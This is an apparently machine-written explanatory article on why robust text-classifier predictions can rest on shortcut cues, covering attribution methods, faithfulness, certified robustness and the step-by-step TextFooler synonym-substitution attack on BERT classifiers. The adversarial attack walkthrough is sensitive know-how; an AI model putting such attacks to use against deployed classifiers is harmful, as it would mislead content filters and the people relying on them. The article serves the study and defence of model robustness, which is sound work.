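# Why a robust prediction can still rest on shortcuts: trustworthiness and robustness in text classifiers

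## Text classifiers, shortcuts and what "trustworthy" means here

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list: spam or not spam, positive or negative review, toxic or harmless comment. Usually it also gives a probability for each label. Developers fit the classifier to texts that people have already labelled instead of writing the rules themselves, so even they may not know which words determine a given label. A classifier can therefore give the right label because of words that have nothing to do with the question, and this may not show in its accuracy score.

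### How a classifier comes by its cues

The simplest classifiers count words. Wang and Culotta (2020) use one as an illustration in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*. It turns each sentence into a list x, which records how often each word in the vocabulary occurs. A second list, θ, gives each word a weight. The classifier multiplies each count by the word's weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−θ·x)). Training means choosing the weights that minimise a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's outputs move away from the labels people gave. Neural networks such as BERT, a Google language model used in many studies in this field, replace the counts with far more complex representations of the text, but developers still fit them to labels by minimising a loss.

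The loss depends only on the labels and the outputs, not on whether a word is a good reason for a label. If a word turns up more often in one class than in the other, giving it some weight will tend to lower the loss. When Wang and Culotta fitted their word-counting classifier to sentences from film reviews, "enjoyable" and "masterpiece" got large positive weights, but so did "animated" and "Spielberg". "Seagal", the name of a martial-arts actor, got a more negative weight than "failure". Steven Spielberg has made many films that reviewers liked, so his name is predictive, but a reviewer can mention him and still pan the film.

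A shortcut is a cue of this sort, which goes with a label in the training data but does not justify it. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) defines the term a little differently, as a decision rule that a model has learned from its training data and that one would not expect to hold after a slight change in the data. The two definitions mostly cover the same cues, but not always. For example, BERT classifiers trained on IMDB film reviews largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a phrase like "3 out of 10". That phrase is a good reason to call a review negative, but the classifier may have learned little about reviews that lack a rating.

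Developers normally test a classifier on held-out texts from the same collection as the training texts. Wang and Culotta point out that the same coincidences then hold in both sets, so a shortcut doesn't lower the test score. It can cause errors later, for instance if the classifier has learned to treat the name "Spielberg" as a sign of a positive review and Spielberg then makes a bad film.

### The newsgroup classifier

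Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin give the best-known example in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). They trained a classifier to tell posts in a Christianity newsgroup from posts in an atheism newsgroup, and it labelled 94% of held-out posts correctly. When they checked which words had produced an individual prediction, they found "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which came from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those texts belonged to the atheism class. Removing the headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of frequent posters.

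To test the classifier outside the newsgroups, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each of the two subjects. The classifier labeled 57.3% of them correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. They also trained a second version after deleting by hand many of the words unrelated to religion. This version was less accurate on the held-out posts (88.6%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing by held-out accuracy would have selected the version that did worse on the web pages.

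The shortcuts may not explain the whole collapse. The cleaned version also lost nearly 20 points in the move from posts to web pages, so either some shortcuts remained after the cleaning or web pages are harder for a classifier trained on posts. But the two classifiers' ranking reversed, and the only difference between them was the deleted words.

### Three ways to make an attribution

The list with "Posting" at the top is an attribution, which gives each word of a text a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sorts the methods for computing these scores into several families, three of which matter most for what follows.

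**Omission** measures a word's importance by deleting it, running the classifier again and seeing how much the output changes. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, compute the log-probability of the correct label with and without the word, and take the relative change as the word's importance. The score is negative when the classifier does better without the word. In the positive review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", "skip" scored −0.83, so the network had evidently treated it as a sign of a negative review. The method works poorly when words are redundant. If each of two words is enough for the label on its own, deleting either one changes little, and both look unimportant. Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar problem with decision trees, where changing a single word often had no effect on the prediction.

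Gradients measure how sensitive a classifier's decision is to each word. A neural network represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers, and the derivative of a label's score with respect to the embedding is how fast the score would change if those numbers changed slightly. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP (2015)* adopts this idea from computer vision. The score S is a complicated function of the embedding e, but close to the actual text it can be approximated by a straight line, S(e) ≈ w·e + b, and the size of w indicates how sensitive the decision is to that word. Since w has as many components as the embedding, it must be reduced to one number. Some researchers take its length, while others multiply it by the embedding, which gives a score with a sign. A very confident classifier may hardly react to small changes, so every gradient is near zero. Integrated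 gradients, a variant, addresses this by averaging the gradient over many steps between a blank input and the real text.

**LIME.** The name stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", and this is the method Ribeiro and colleagues introduced and used on the newsgroup posts. It needs no access to the inside of the classifier. It goes as follows:

1. Make a large number of copies of the text, thousands of them, each with a random selection of words removed.
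2. Run the classifier f on every copy z and record the probability it gives to the label.
3. Give each copy a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original text and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Copies that kept most of their words count for more.
4. Fit a simple linear model g, which uses only the presence or absence of at most K words, so as to make the sum of π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² as small as possible.

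The coefficients of g are the attribution. They describe how the classifier behaves around this one text and may be quite wrong elsewhere. LIME handles redundancy better than removing one word at a time does, because its copies omit words in many combinations. But g is linear, so if the effect of one word depends on the presence of another, g can only divide that effect between the two words.

These methods often disagree. For one film-review sentence and one BERT classifier, Bastings and colleagues found that "eastwood" was the most important word according to gradient length, but the least important according to LIME and the gradient-times-embedding score. A developer who suspected the classifier of relying on actors' names could not tell from these rankings whether it did.

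To test which attribution methods can be trusted, Bastings and colleagues built classifiers whose reasons they knew in advance. They inserted artificial marker words into copies of real texts, relabelled the copies according to the markers, and trained classifiers on the copies and originals together. In some versions a single marker determined the label; in others, the label depended on two markers appearing together or in a certain order. The resulting classifiers scored 99.7% or more on test texts whose labels followed the markers, while classifiers that had never seen the markers in training scored 50%. The trained classifiers were therefore relying on the markers, so a good attribution method should rank the markers highest.

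For BERT, the length of the gradient recovered at least 99% of the markers in seven of nine combinations of dataset and rule, while gradient times embedding recovered between 29% and 59%. For an LSTM, an older type of network, gradient times embedding recovered every marker when one marker fixed the label, but the length of the gradient recovered only about half of them when the rule involved two. LIME, with enough copies, was nearly perfect on BERT for single markers and recovered between 59% and 88% for pairs. An attribution method can therefore work very well for one kind of model and poorly for another, which makes it hard for a developer to choose one without knowing what kind of shortcut to expect.

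### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities we might want in an explanation such as an attribution. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people.

Suppose the newsgroup classifier correctly labels a post as atheism, and an attribution ranks "Posting" and "Host" as the most important words. This explanation is implausible, because no reader would accept header words as grounds for the label, but as far as anyone can tell it is faithful. A developer could add a second program, trained on explanations that people have written, that prints "The author argues that there is no God." Readers would find this convincing, and it may even be true of the post. But the classifier relied on the header, so the explanation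 is plausible and unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg mention generators of this type as a case where training makes explanations plausible but doesn't guarantee that they are faithful. They suspect that plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination, for example when a judge reads a prediction about reoffending and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

Plausibility is fairly easy to measure by asking people. Faithfulness is much harder to measure, and people can't judge it for us, because someone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users who see explanations don't show that those explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to rely on the content-word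 highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides.

The usual tests delete words from the text instead. The highlighted words score well on comprehensiveness if deleting them makes the classifier much less confident, and on sufficiency if they alone are enough to preserve the prediction. Such deletions can produce texts unlike any in the training data, which makes it hard to tell what caused a change in the classifier's output. Sun still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model will misdescribe it somewhere.

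### Trust, trustworthiness and robustness

The title question of the LIME paper was about trust, which *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes from trustworthiness. That paper discusses decision-making software in general. It treats trust as a person's attitude towards a system and trustworthiness as a property of the system itself. For example, a judge may greatly trust a program for assessing defendants that is in fact racist, and an elderly driver may distrust a navigation system that works very well.

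Kästner and colleagues define a system as trustworthy to a person in a given context if and only if (a) it works properly in that context, and (b) the person would be justified in believing that it does, if they came to believe it. The person need not actually hold this belief. Neither part requires trust, so the navigation system can be trustworthy even though its owner, who knows how reliable it is, does not trust it. Part (b) makes trustworthiness relative to a person. A new system for detecting cancer may be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it but not to an oncologist who knows nothing about how it works. Kästner and colleagues deliberately leave "works properly" vague, and say only that it can require more than the written specification. For example, a hiring system has to be fair even if nobody listed fairness as a requirement.

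Researchers who test text classifiers have adopted this definition and made it stricter. Cho, Cousins-Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Trustworthiness Testing for Machine Learning Classifiers*, summarize it as being right for the right reasons. Nguyen Tung, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers*, apply it to single predictions, calling a prediction trustworthy if it is correct and the reasoning behind it is plausible. They add that a model with mostly trustworthy predictions is not necessarily trustworthy as a whole.

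This is a substantial change, because part (b) of the original definition is about a person's grounds for a belief, which need not include any knowledge of the model's reasons. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence (2020)* allows for two sources of warranted trust, a system's reasoning and its outward behaviour, and a long record of correct answers would be an example of the second. The newsgroup classifier's good record supported the belief that it would do well on more posts from the same newsgroups, but it was a poor guide to how the classifier would do on web pages. When the texts may change, it matters what the predictions are based on, which is the reason for the tighter definition.

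A plausible explanation is evidence about a prediction only if it is also faithful. Cho and colleagues say that they assume LIME's explanations are faithful and use plausibility as a stand-in for trustworthiness when they judge explanations automatically. Defined without reference to plausibility, a trustworthy prediction in the narrow sense is one that is correct and rests on cues that justify it.

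A prediction is robust for a stated set of altered texts if it stays the same for every text in the set. A synonym test replaces some words of a text with others of nearly the same meaning, so that a human reader would give the altered text the same label, and then runs the classifier on it.

Much of the field uses "trustworthy" far more broadly than this. Cho and colleagues note that the word generally covers several properties, including robustness, security, transparency, fairness and safety. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow (2025)* divides trustworthiness into four dimensions and places robustness under one of them, stability. In *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems*, Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues survey several such schemes, including the seven characteristics in the risk framework of NIST,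 the US standards institute, and an international standard that refers to "the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Their own proposal has two pillars, a system's ability to do its job dependably and people's ability to assess whether it does. These are similar to the two parts that Kästner and colleagues describe.

If robustness is part of trustworthiness, a system that fails a synonym test is by definition less trustworthy to that extent, and there is nothing to discover about how the two are related. They are separate properties only in the narrow sense of trustworthiness, which lets us ask whether a prediction might have either without the other.

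## Why neither property implies the other

Robustness concerns the labels a classifier gives to a whole set of similar texts, while trustworthiness, in the narrow sense, concerns its grounds for labeling one text. A classifier that weights only three words is enough to show that a prediction can have either property without the other.

### The two definitions

Let f(x) be the label that a classifier f gives to a text x, and let S(x) be the perturbation set, which contains x itself and every altered version of x that a test allows. The prediction is robust if

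f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x).

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) call this local discrete robustness in *The King is Naked*. It is local because it concerns a single text, and discrete because the changes are to whole words.

The definition means little without a specific S(x). In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019), each word has a list of allowed substitutes that includes the word itself, and S(x) contains every text formed by picking one entry from each list. Each list starts from the word's eight nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors that keeps antonyms far apart, and a language model then removes substitutes that would make the text too unnatural. The size of S(x) is the product of the list lengths, so ten replaceable words with nine choices each give about 3.5 billion texts. For IMDB film reviews, the median size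 is 10^31.

Nobody can run a classifier on that many texts, so a search can miss a text that the classifier labels differently. Jia and colleagues instead calculate an upper bound on the classifier's error over the whole set. If the bound is low enough to rule out a mistake, they have a certificate, or proof, that the prediction is robust. If it isn't, the prediction may still be robust, because the bound can be higher than the actual error.

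Jia and colleagues count a prediction as robust only if every text x′ in the set gets the true label y*, so that f(x′) = y*. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses the same condition. Under this condition, a wrong prediction is never robust, even if it is stable. For correct predictions, the two versions are equivalent.

Nguyen Tung and colleagues consider a text classifier's correct prediction trustworthy if the reasoning behind it is plausible, meaning that the words that contributed most are semantically related to the predicted class. Relatedness is broader than similarity. "Desk" and "table" are similar in meaning, while "desk" and "chair", or "penguin" and "Antarctica", are only related. So "slow" can be a good reason to call a review negative without being a synonym of "negative".

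A tester needs only the classifier's outputs on S(x) to establish robustness, plus the true label under the stricter definition. Establishing trustworthiness also requires knowing which cues produced the output and judging whether they are good reasons for the label. The outputs on S(x) are poor evidence about this because the texts in S(x) are so alike. They are supposed to share a meaning, so a good reason present in one is normally present in all of them, as are many bad reasons.

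The sets of substitutes don't always preserve meaning. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska point out that "good" and "bad" often lie close together in the embeddings researchers draw substitutes from. The sets also leave out most ways of saying the same thing. A classifier that is robust on "the movie was good" will handle "the film was nice", but the result doesn't extend to "an enjoyable thriller".

### A classifier that always gives the same answer

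A prediction can be robust without resting on cues that justify it. The simplest example is a classifier that labels every text negative. It gives x and every x′ in S(x) the same label, whatever S(x) contains, so all its predictions are robust. But no word in any text contributes to these predictions, so they don't rest on cues that justify them.

A prediction can be robust without being justified even if the definition of robustness also requires the true label. If half the reviews in a collection are negative, a classifier that labels every review negative is right about that half, and it stays right after any substitution that keeps those reviews negative. Half its predictions are therefore provably robust under the stricter definition, but none of them has any justification.

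Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, use a constant classifier for a related purpose. They split a classifier's robust error, the share of inputs for which some allowed change gives a wrong label, into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of unchanged inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an allowed change could move across its decision boundary. Robust error is the sum of the two. In one example, each input is a number between 0 and 1, the true label alternates between stripes of width ε, and an allowed change moves the number by up to ε. A classifier that follows the stripes exactly has a natural error of 0 but a robust error of 1, because every input is within ε of the next stripe. A classifier that always answers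 "positive" has a natural error of 1/2 and a boundary error of 0, so its robust error is 1/2, the lowest that any classifier can achieve here.

Choosing between the two by robust error would favor the classifier that ignores its input. The example is somewhat artificial, because a change that crosses into the next stripe also changes the true label, so the first classifier is right to change its prediction. Synonym tests try to exclude such changes. When they succeed, a classifier that labels every text correctly is also robust on every text, so the trade-off in this example does not apply. The constant classifier is still robust in these tests, because it is robust for any choice of S(x).

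### A robust prediction with bad reasons

A developer would soon notice a constant classifier from its accuracy. The same gap can open up in a classifier that reads the text and usually gets it right. Consider a word-counting classifier that starts from a bias of −1.0, adds a weight for each word, and calls a review negative if the total is above 0. The weights are +2.0 for "back", +1.5 for "through" and +0.5 for "slow". The negative review "I went back through it and it was still slow" contains each of these once, and its other words have a weight of 0. Its score is

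−1.0 + 2.0 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 3.0,

so the classifier correctly labels it negative.

Suppose that a synonym test allows only "slow" to change, and that the substitute with the lowest weight is "unhurried", at −0.4. The lowest possible score is then −1.0 + 2.0 + 1.5 − 0.4 = 2.1. Because the classifier adds up weights, no other text in S(x) can score lower, so this calculation is a certificate of robustness. But "back" and "through" supply 3.5 of the 4.0 points of positive weight (87.5%), and neither word has anything to do with whether the reviewer liked the book. The weights are a faithful attribution in a classifier this simple, so this result can't be an artifact of an explanation method.

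The bad reasons can cause errors when the text changes in other ways. Removing "back" and "through" lowers the score to −0.5, so the classifier labels a plainly negative review positive. A positive review with the word "superb", which has a weight of −2.0, scores −3.0 and is labeled correctly, but adding "back" and "through" raises the score to +0.5 and makes the label negative. The certificate covers neither case, because neither text is in S(x). Nguyen Tung and colleagues produced both kinds of error in a BERT classifier, starting from an Amazon review whose label had stayed the same under synonym substitutions.

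They conclude that the problems of trustworthiness and robustness overlap but are not the same. They write that a robust prediction can rely on "some justifiable shortcut reasons" and go wrong later, when the shortcuts are absent or occur in texts of the opposite class. "Justifiable" seems to be a misprint for "unjustifiable". By their own definition, a correct prediction with justifiable reasons would be trustworthy, so the sentence as printed would not describe a difference between the two properties.

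The scores on S(x) cannot distinguish the first classifier, which has bad reasons for its prediction, from one with a good reason. Suppose a second classifier has the same bias, a weight of 0 for "back" and "through", and 3.5 extra points for "slow" and for each of its substitutes. "Slow" now has a weight of 4.0 and "unhurried" 3.1. The review scores 3.0, and its lowest score on S(x) is 2.1. The two classifiers give identical scores to every text in S(x), so they receive identical certificates. But the second has the good reason, because it relies entirely on "slow" and still gives the review 3.0 when "back" and "through" are removed.

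Formal work on explanations leads to the same conclusion. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) defines a robust explanation as a set of words that, if they stay fixed, keep the prediction the same under any allowed change to the rest. By this definition, the certificate proves that the words other than "slow" are enough to preserve the label. It doesn't show that the classifier relies on those words, because the same is true of the second classifier, where they have no weight and every allowed substitute for "slow" is sufficient by itself.

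If the prediction holds even when every word may change, the empty set is a robust explanation. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) use nearly the same definition for image classifiers in *VeriX*, and note that in this case there is no valid explanation until one allows larger changes. But larger changes can make the explanation include every word. For a ten-word review of a *Lord of the Rings* film, La Malfa and colleagues found that when each word's embedding could move by 0.1, the smallest robust explanation was the entire review.

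A classifier may also keep its label across S(x) while the words it relies on change. In *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, Chen and Ji (2022) describe a model that correctly labels both a positive film review and a version with synonyms substituted. According to integrated gradients, the most important word was "clever" in the original and "cinema" in the altered text. The same model misclassified a negative review when "pesky" replaced "dull", and it again relied on "cinema". Chen and Ji argue that a robust model should make the same predictions for the same reasons.

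A model of this kind would fail their stricter standard, but the first classifier above would pass. It relies mainly on "back" and "through" both before and after "unhurried" replaces "slow", so its reasons are consistent even though they are bad.

### A good reason that a synonym can defeat

A prediction can also be trustworthy without being robust. If the weights of "back" and "through" are changed to 0 and that of "slow" to +1.5, the review scores −1.0 + 1.5 = 0.5. The label is still correct, and the prediction is trustworthy because it depends on a single word that justifies the label. But replacing "slow" with "unhurried" lowers the score to −1.4 and changes the label.

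In these examples, a prediction is robust if its original score is larger than the biggest drop that the substitutions can cause, whether or not the reasons behind it are good. The justified prediction is fragile because its score is 0.5 and the drop is 1.9, while the shortcut prediction is robust with a score of 3.0 and a drop of 0.9. Adding a shortcut can even make a fragile prediction robust. If "back" regains its weight of +2.0 in the fragile classifier, the review scores 2.5 before the substitution and 0.6 after it. The prediction is now robust because the added weight is on a word that the test does not replace.

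The change of label may be partly reasonable, because "unhurried" is arguably kinder than "slow" and a reviewer could mean it as praise. In that case, the list of substitutes would be at fault. But the label would change by the same arithmetic if the substitute were "sluggish" and the classifier had learned a weight of −0.4 for it, perhaps from a few favourable reviews that happened to contain the word.

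All four combinations are possible with the same review and the same bias of −1.0:

| Prediction | "back" | "through" | "slow" | "unhurried" | Score | Score with "unhurried" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust and trustworthy | 0 | 0 | +4.0 | +3.1 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Robust but not trustworthy | +2.0 | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.4 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Trustworthy but not robust | 0 | 0 | +1.5 | −0.4 | 0.5 | −1.4 |
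| Neither | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.3 |

Nguyen Tung and colleagues give a real example of the justified but fragile case. A classifier labelled a film review positive, mainly because of the words "entertaining" and "unbelievable". They then ran two attacks, programs that search for small changes to a text that will alter its label. An existing attack, A2T, changed the label only after replacing both "entertaining" with "fun" and "unbelievable" with "extraordinary". Their own attack searches for words with similar meanings that the classifier associates only weakly with the predicted class. It made the label negative by replacing just "entertaining" with "humorous".

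"Entertaining" is a very good reason for a positive label. "Unbelievable" is more doubtful, since it can also be a complaint about the plot. After the substitution, the decisive word was "awfully", which the classifier treated as negative even though people often use it just to mean "very". The prediction's fragility therefore exposed a questionable cue, but that cue had counted against the original prediction.

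Their figures allow only a rough estimate of how common such cases are. In a collection of social media posts labelled for hate speech, they rated 3,002 of 3,306 correct predictions (91%) as trustworthy, and their attack succeeded 35% of the time. If both rates held for the same predictions, at least 26% would have to be both trustworthy and fragile, because the two rates add up to 126%, which is 26 points more than 100%. For a collection of posts about mental health, the rates were 62% and 81%, which gives at least 43%.

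These minimums are only as reliable as the attack results and ratings used to calculate them. The attacks were run on larger samples than the ratings, and some substitutions changed the meaning. In one post, the attack replaced "depression" with "stressors". If a classifier is meant to identify the cause of someone's distress, changing its prediction in response may be correct.

### When robustness would be evidence of good reasons

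Testing robustness can reveal something about a classifier's reasons if the perturbation set includes changes to the suspect words. La Malfa and colleagues call a decision biased if changing only protected words, which should not affect the decision, can alter the label. One of their examples is a film director's name. Suppose a tester treats "back" and "through" as protected in the first classifier and replaces them with words of weight 0. The score falls to −0.5 and the label changes, which shows that the decision is biased.

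However, the outcome depends on the substitutes. If the replacements for "back" and "through" have a combined weight above 0.5, the review stays negative and the classifier passes. This could easily happen with synonyms, because words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar texts. A classifier that has learned a shortcut from one may therefore have learned it from the others too.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, state the requirement in general terms. Let Z be some information that should not influence the prediction, such as a film's genre when the task is to predict a reviewer's star rating. Let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A classifier is counterfactually invariant to Z if

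f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

For example, a tester might replace "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, with "Hugh Grant", an actor in romances, and check that the predicted rating does not change. Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant classifier depends only on the part of the text that Z does not affect. Invariance to synonyms gives no such guarantee about the reasons for a prediction.

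Using invariance requires someone to decide what Z is, and Veitch and colleagues say that each analyst must judge, for the task at hand, whether a given dependence is spurious. Nor can anyone verify invariance from ordinary data, because nobody observes the same review written about a film of another genre. Analysts can instead check a statistical consequence of invariance. If the reviewer's opinion shapes the text, then an invariant classifier's predictions must be independent of genre among reviews with the same star rating. A classifier can satisfy this condition without being invariant, so passing the check is only partial evidence.

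Even complete invariance isn't enough, since the constant classifier is invariant to every Z. To get from robustness to good reasons, we would have to assume all of the following:

- The changes in S(x) leave the true label as it is.
- S(x) varies every cue that would not justify the label, including those that nobody has thought to suspect.
- The replacements do not bring the same learned association back in.
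- The classifier responds to the text at all, as it would show by getting texts of both classes right.

Under these assumptions, a robust and correct prediction can rest only on good cues. Synonym tests are meant to check the first assumption and ordinary accuracy tests address the last, but the middle two are much harder to meet. One could object that trustworthiness is then just robustness to a wider set of changes. Whether that is true depends on which changes the wider set would need to contain.

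Some evidence comes from experiments on image classifiers that varied the shortcut itself. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and planted shortcuts that correlated with the correct label in training: a coloured square in the corner, a particular kind of background, or a tint over the whole image. In a test set, they assigned the shortcuts at random, so accuracy there measured robustness to the loss of the shortcut.

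Training on images that showed only the clothing raised this accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, and the models came to rely more on the clothing. The gains were clearest for the square and the background, which the researchers could cut away, and weaker for the tint, which also covered the clothing. Training that instead pushed the attributions towards the clothing put up to 14 points more of their mass there, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Neither kind of improvement reliably came with more faithful explanations. A model's attributions can therefore become more plausible while its behaviour hardly changes, which is a reason to be cautious about any definition of trustworthiness that relies on plausibility.

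Robustness may still be evidence for the other half of the definition, correctness. In *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) keep the input fixed and measure how far the model's learned probabilities can shift before the prediction changes. On benchmark datasets, predictions that could withstand larger shifts tended to be correct more often, and in this sense they call robustness an indicator of trustworthiness.

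A shortcut can also make a prediction robust. A naive Bayes classifier multiplies the probabilities of the features under each class and picks the class with the larger product. On the newsgroup posts, the header word "Posting" would multiply the odds for atheism many times over, so the prediction would be hard to overturn and usually correct.

Conversely, a prediction made for good reasons would also be robust if the classifier treated synonyms alike. The fragile prediction above failed because "slow" and "unhurried" had very different weights. If "unhurried" had a weight of +1.2, the score would stay above zero, at 0.2. Chen and Ji train for this by penalizing the difference in importance between a word and its substitute. The penalty applies to any pair of words that the attack swaps, so it would reduce the difference between "back" and its substitutes just as readily as the difference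 between "slow" and "unhurried".

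## How a shortcut passes a word-substitution test

A tester can search for a word substitution that changes the label, or try to prove that none exists. A prediction that rests on a shortcut can pass both kinds of test. The reason it passes depends on which words the tester replaces and which words the tester substitutes for them.

### Searching for a label change

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced a search program named TextFooler. It needs no access to the inside of the classifier, only the label and the probabilities for each text it submits. Given a text that the classifier labels correctly, it works as follows:

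1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the probability of the correct label falls. If the deletion changes the label, add the rise in the probability of the new label. Rank the words by this score.
2. Drop stop words such as "the", "when" and "none" from the ranking, because replacing them tends to break the grammar.
3. Take the top remaining word and collect up to 50 near synonyms. These are words whose vectors have a cosine similarity of more than 0.7 with its own, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.
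4. Discard any candidate that is a different part of speech.
5. Put each remaining candidate into the text. Discard it if a sentence encoder, a network that turns a whole text into one vector, rates the result as too different from the text before the swap.
6. If any candidate changes the label, choose the one that keeps the text most similar, and stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the classifier's confidence most, and go on to the next word.

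TextFooler attacks a classifier by replacing words with synonyms, and the attack fails if it runs out of words to replace before the label changes. One film review said the characters were in "contrived situations" and "totally" estranged from reality. TextFooler changed the classifier's label by replacing these words with "engineered circumstances" and "fully". On IMDB reviews, it reduced BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% while replacing only 6.1% of the words on average.

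TextFooler starts with the words that matter most to the classifier, so it may expose shortcuts quickly. But it can do so only if the shortcut is a word it can replace and the classifier responds differently to one of the replacements.

### Proving that no label change exists

Jia and colleagues obtain their certificates with a method named interval bound propagation. A network represents each word as a vector, and for each coordinate of that vector they find the lowest and highest values among the word's allowed substitutes. These ranges form a box that contains every substitute. They then work out the range of every quantity in the network from the ranges of the quantities that feed into it:

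- For a weighted sum, the highest value comes from taking the top of a range where the weight is positive and the bottom where it is negative.
- For a function that only rises, it is enough to apply the function to the two ends of the range.
- For a product, the extremes are among the four products of the end points.

The last step gives a range for each label's score. If the correct label scores highest even in the worst case, the prediction is certified.

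The ranges can be too wide. Suppose "slow" has the vector (1, 3), "sluggish" has (3, 1), and the classifier adds the two coordinates and predicts "negative" if the sum is above 3. Both words sum to 4, so the prediction is robust. But each coordinate runs from 1 to 3, so the box also contains (1, 1), which is neither word's vector and sums to 2. The bound therefore fails to certify a robust prediction.

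Jia and colleagues reduce this problem by training the network to keep the ranges narrow. They minimise (1 − κ) times the ordinary loss plus κ times an upper bound on the loss for the worst text in the set. To check the results, they ran a genetic attack, which keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly changes and combines them. The table gives their results for a convolutional network (CNN) on IMDB and, on SNLI, a simpler network that adds up word vectors. The task in SNLI is to decide whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

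| Training | IMDB, under attack | IMDB, certified | SNLI, under attack | SNLI, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.9% | 0.1% | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| With random substitutions added | 35.2% | 0.3% | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| Certified | 75.0% | 74.2% | 75.0% | 72.7% |

The true share of texts that a classifier labels correctly under every substitution lies between the two figures. The gap is small for certified training but about 61 points for the SNLI classifier trained with random substitutions. For the texts in that gap, neither method shows whether the prediction is robust. Certified training also lowered accuracy on unaltered texts, from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI. Checking 1,000 IMDB reviews took five seconds with the bounds and more than three hours with the attack.

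These networks are small, and the method does not carry over directly to larger ones, because the ranges tend to widen with every layer. When Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, tried it on BERT, the bounds were too loose to use. Recent work in this line still uses small networks. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, train LSTMs and CNNs to have outputs that are neither steep nor sharply curved. If M bounds the slopes and T the curvature, a change δ in the input can move an output by at most

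Σ M_j·|δ_j| + ½ Σ T_jk·|δ_j|·|δ_k|.

With this bound they certified 90.7% of predictions on a dataset from Yahoo.

Certificates for larger models mostly come from randomised smoothing, which runs the classifier on many randomly altered copies of a text and takes a majority vote. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) adopts this approach because it works with any model. In the simplest version, each copy keeps s of the text's n words and masks the rest. Someone who changes d words can affect only the copies that keep at least one of them, and the share of such copies is

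Δ = 1 − C(n−d, s)/C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. For a 20-word text with four words kept, Δ is 20% for one changed word and 37% for two. If there are two labels and one of them gets more than 70% of the vote, changing a single word cannot make it lose.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) builds on this bound to certify large language models. A language model first removes the less informative words, so the certificate covers the shortened text. The method then fills the masked positions with similar words and discards copies whose meaning differs from that of the largest group.

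Zhao and colleagues combine interval bounds with smoothing. A small network with interval bounds turns the text into a vector, then BERT classifies many copies of the vector with random noise added, and the most common label becomes the prediction. This method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews, compared with 68.60% and 83.81% for interval bounds on a small CNN, and 69.20% and 80.63% for SAFER, an earlier smoothing method. Because the noise is sampled, each certificate holds with 99.9% confidence. It applies to the majority vote, not to a single run of BERT.

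### Why the label can stay the same

In the simplest case, the test never changes the shortcut. If a classifier has learned to treat "the" as a sign of a negative review, TextFooler will not detect this because it skips stop words. Certificates can miss a shortcut for the same reason. If a word has no substitutes, its box is a single point, so the classifier can give the word any weight without widening the bound.

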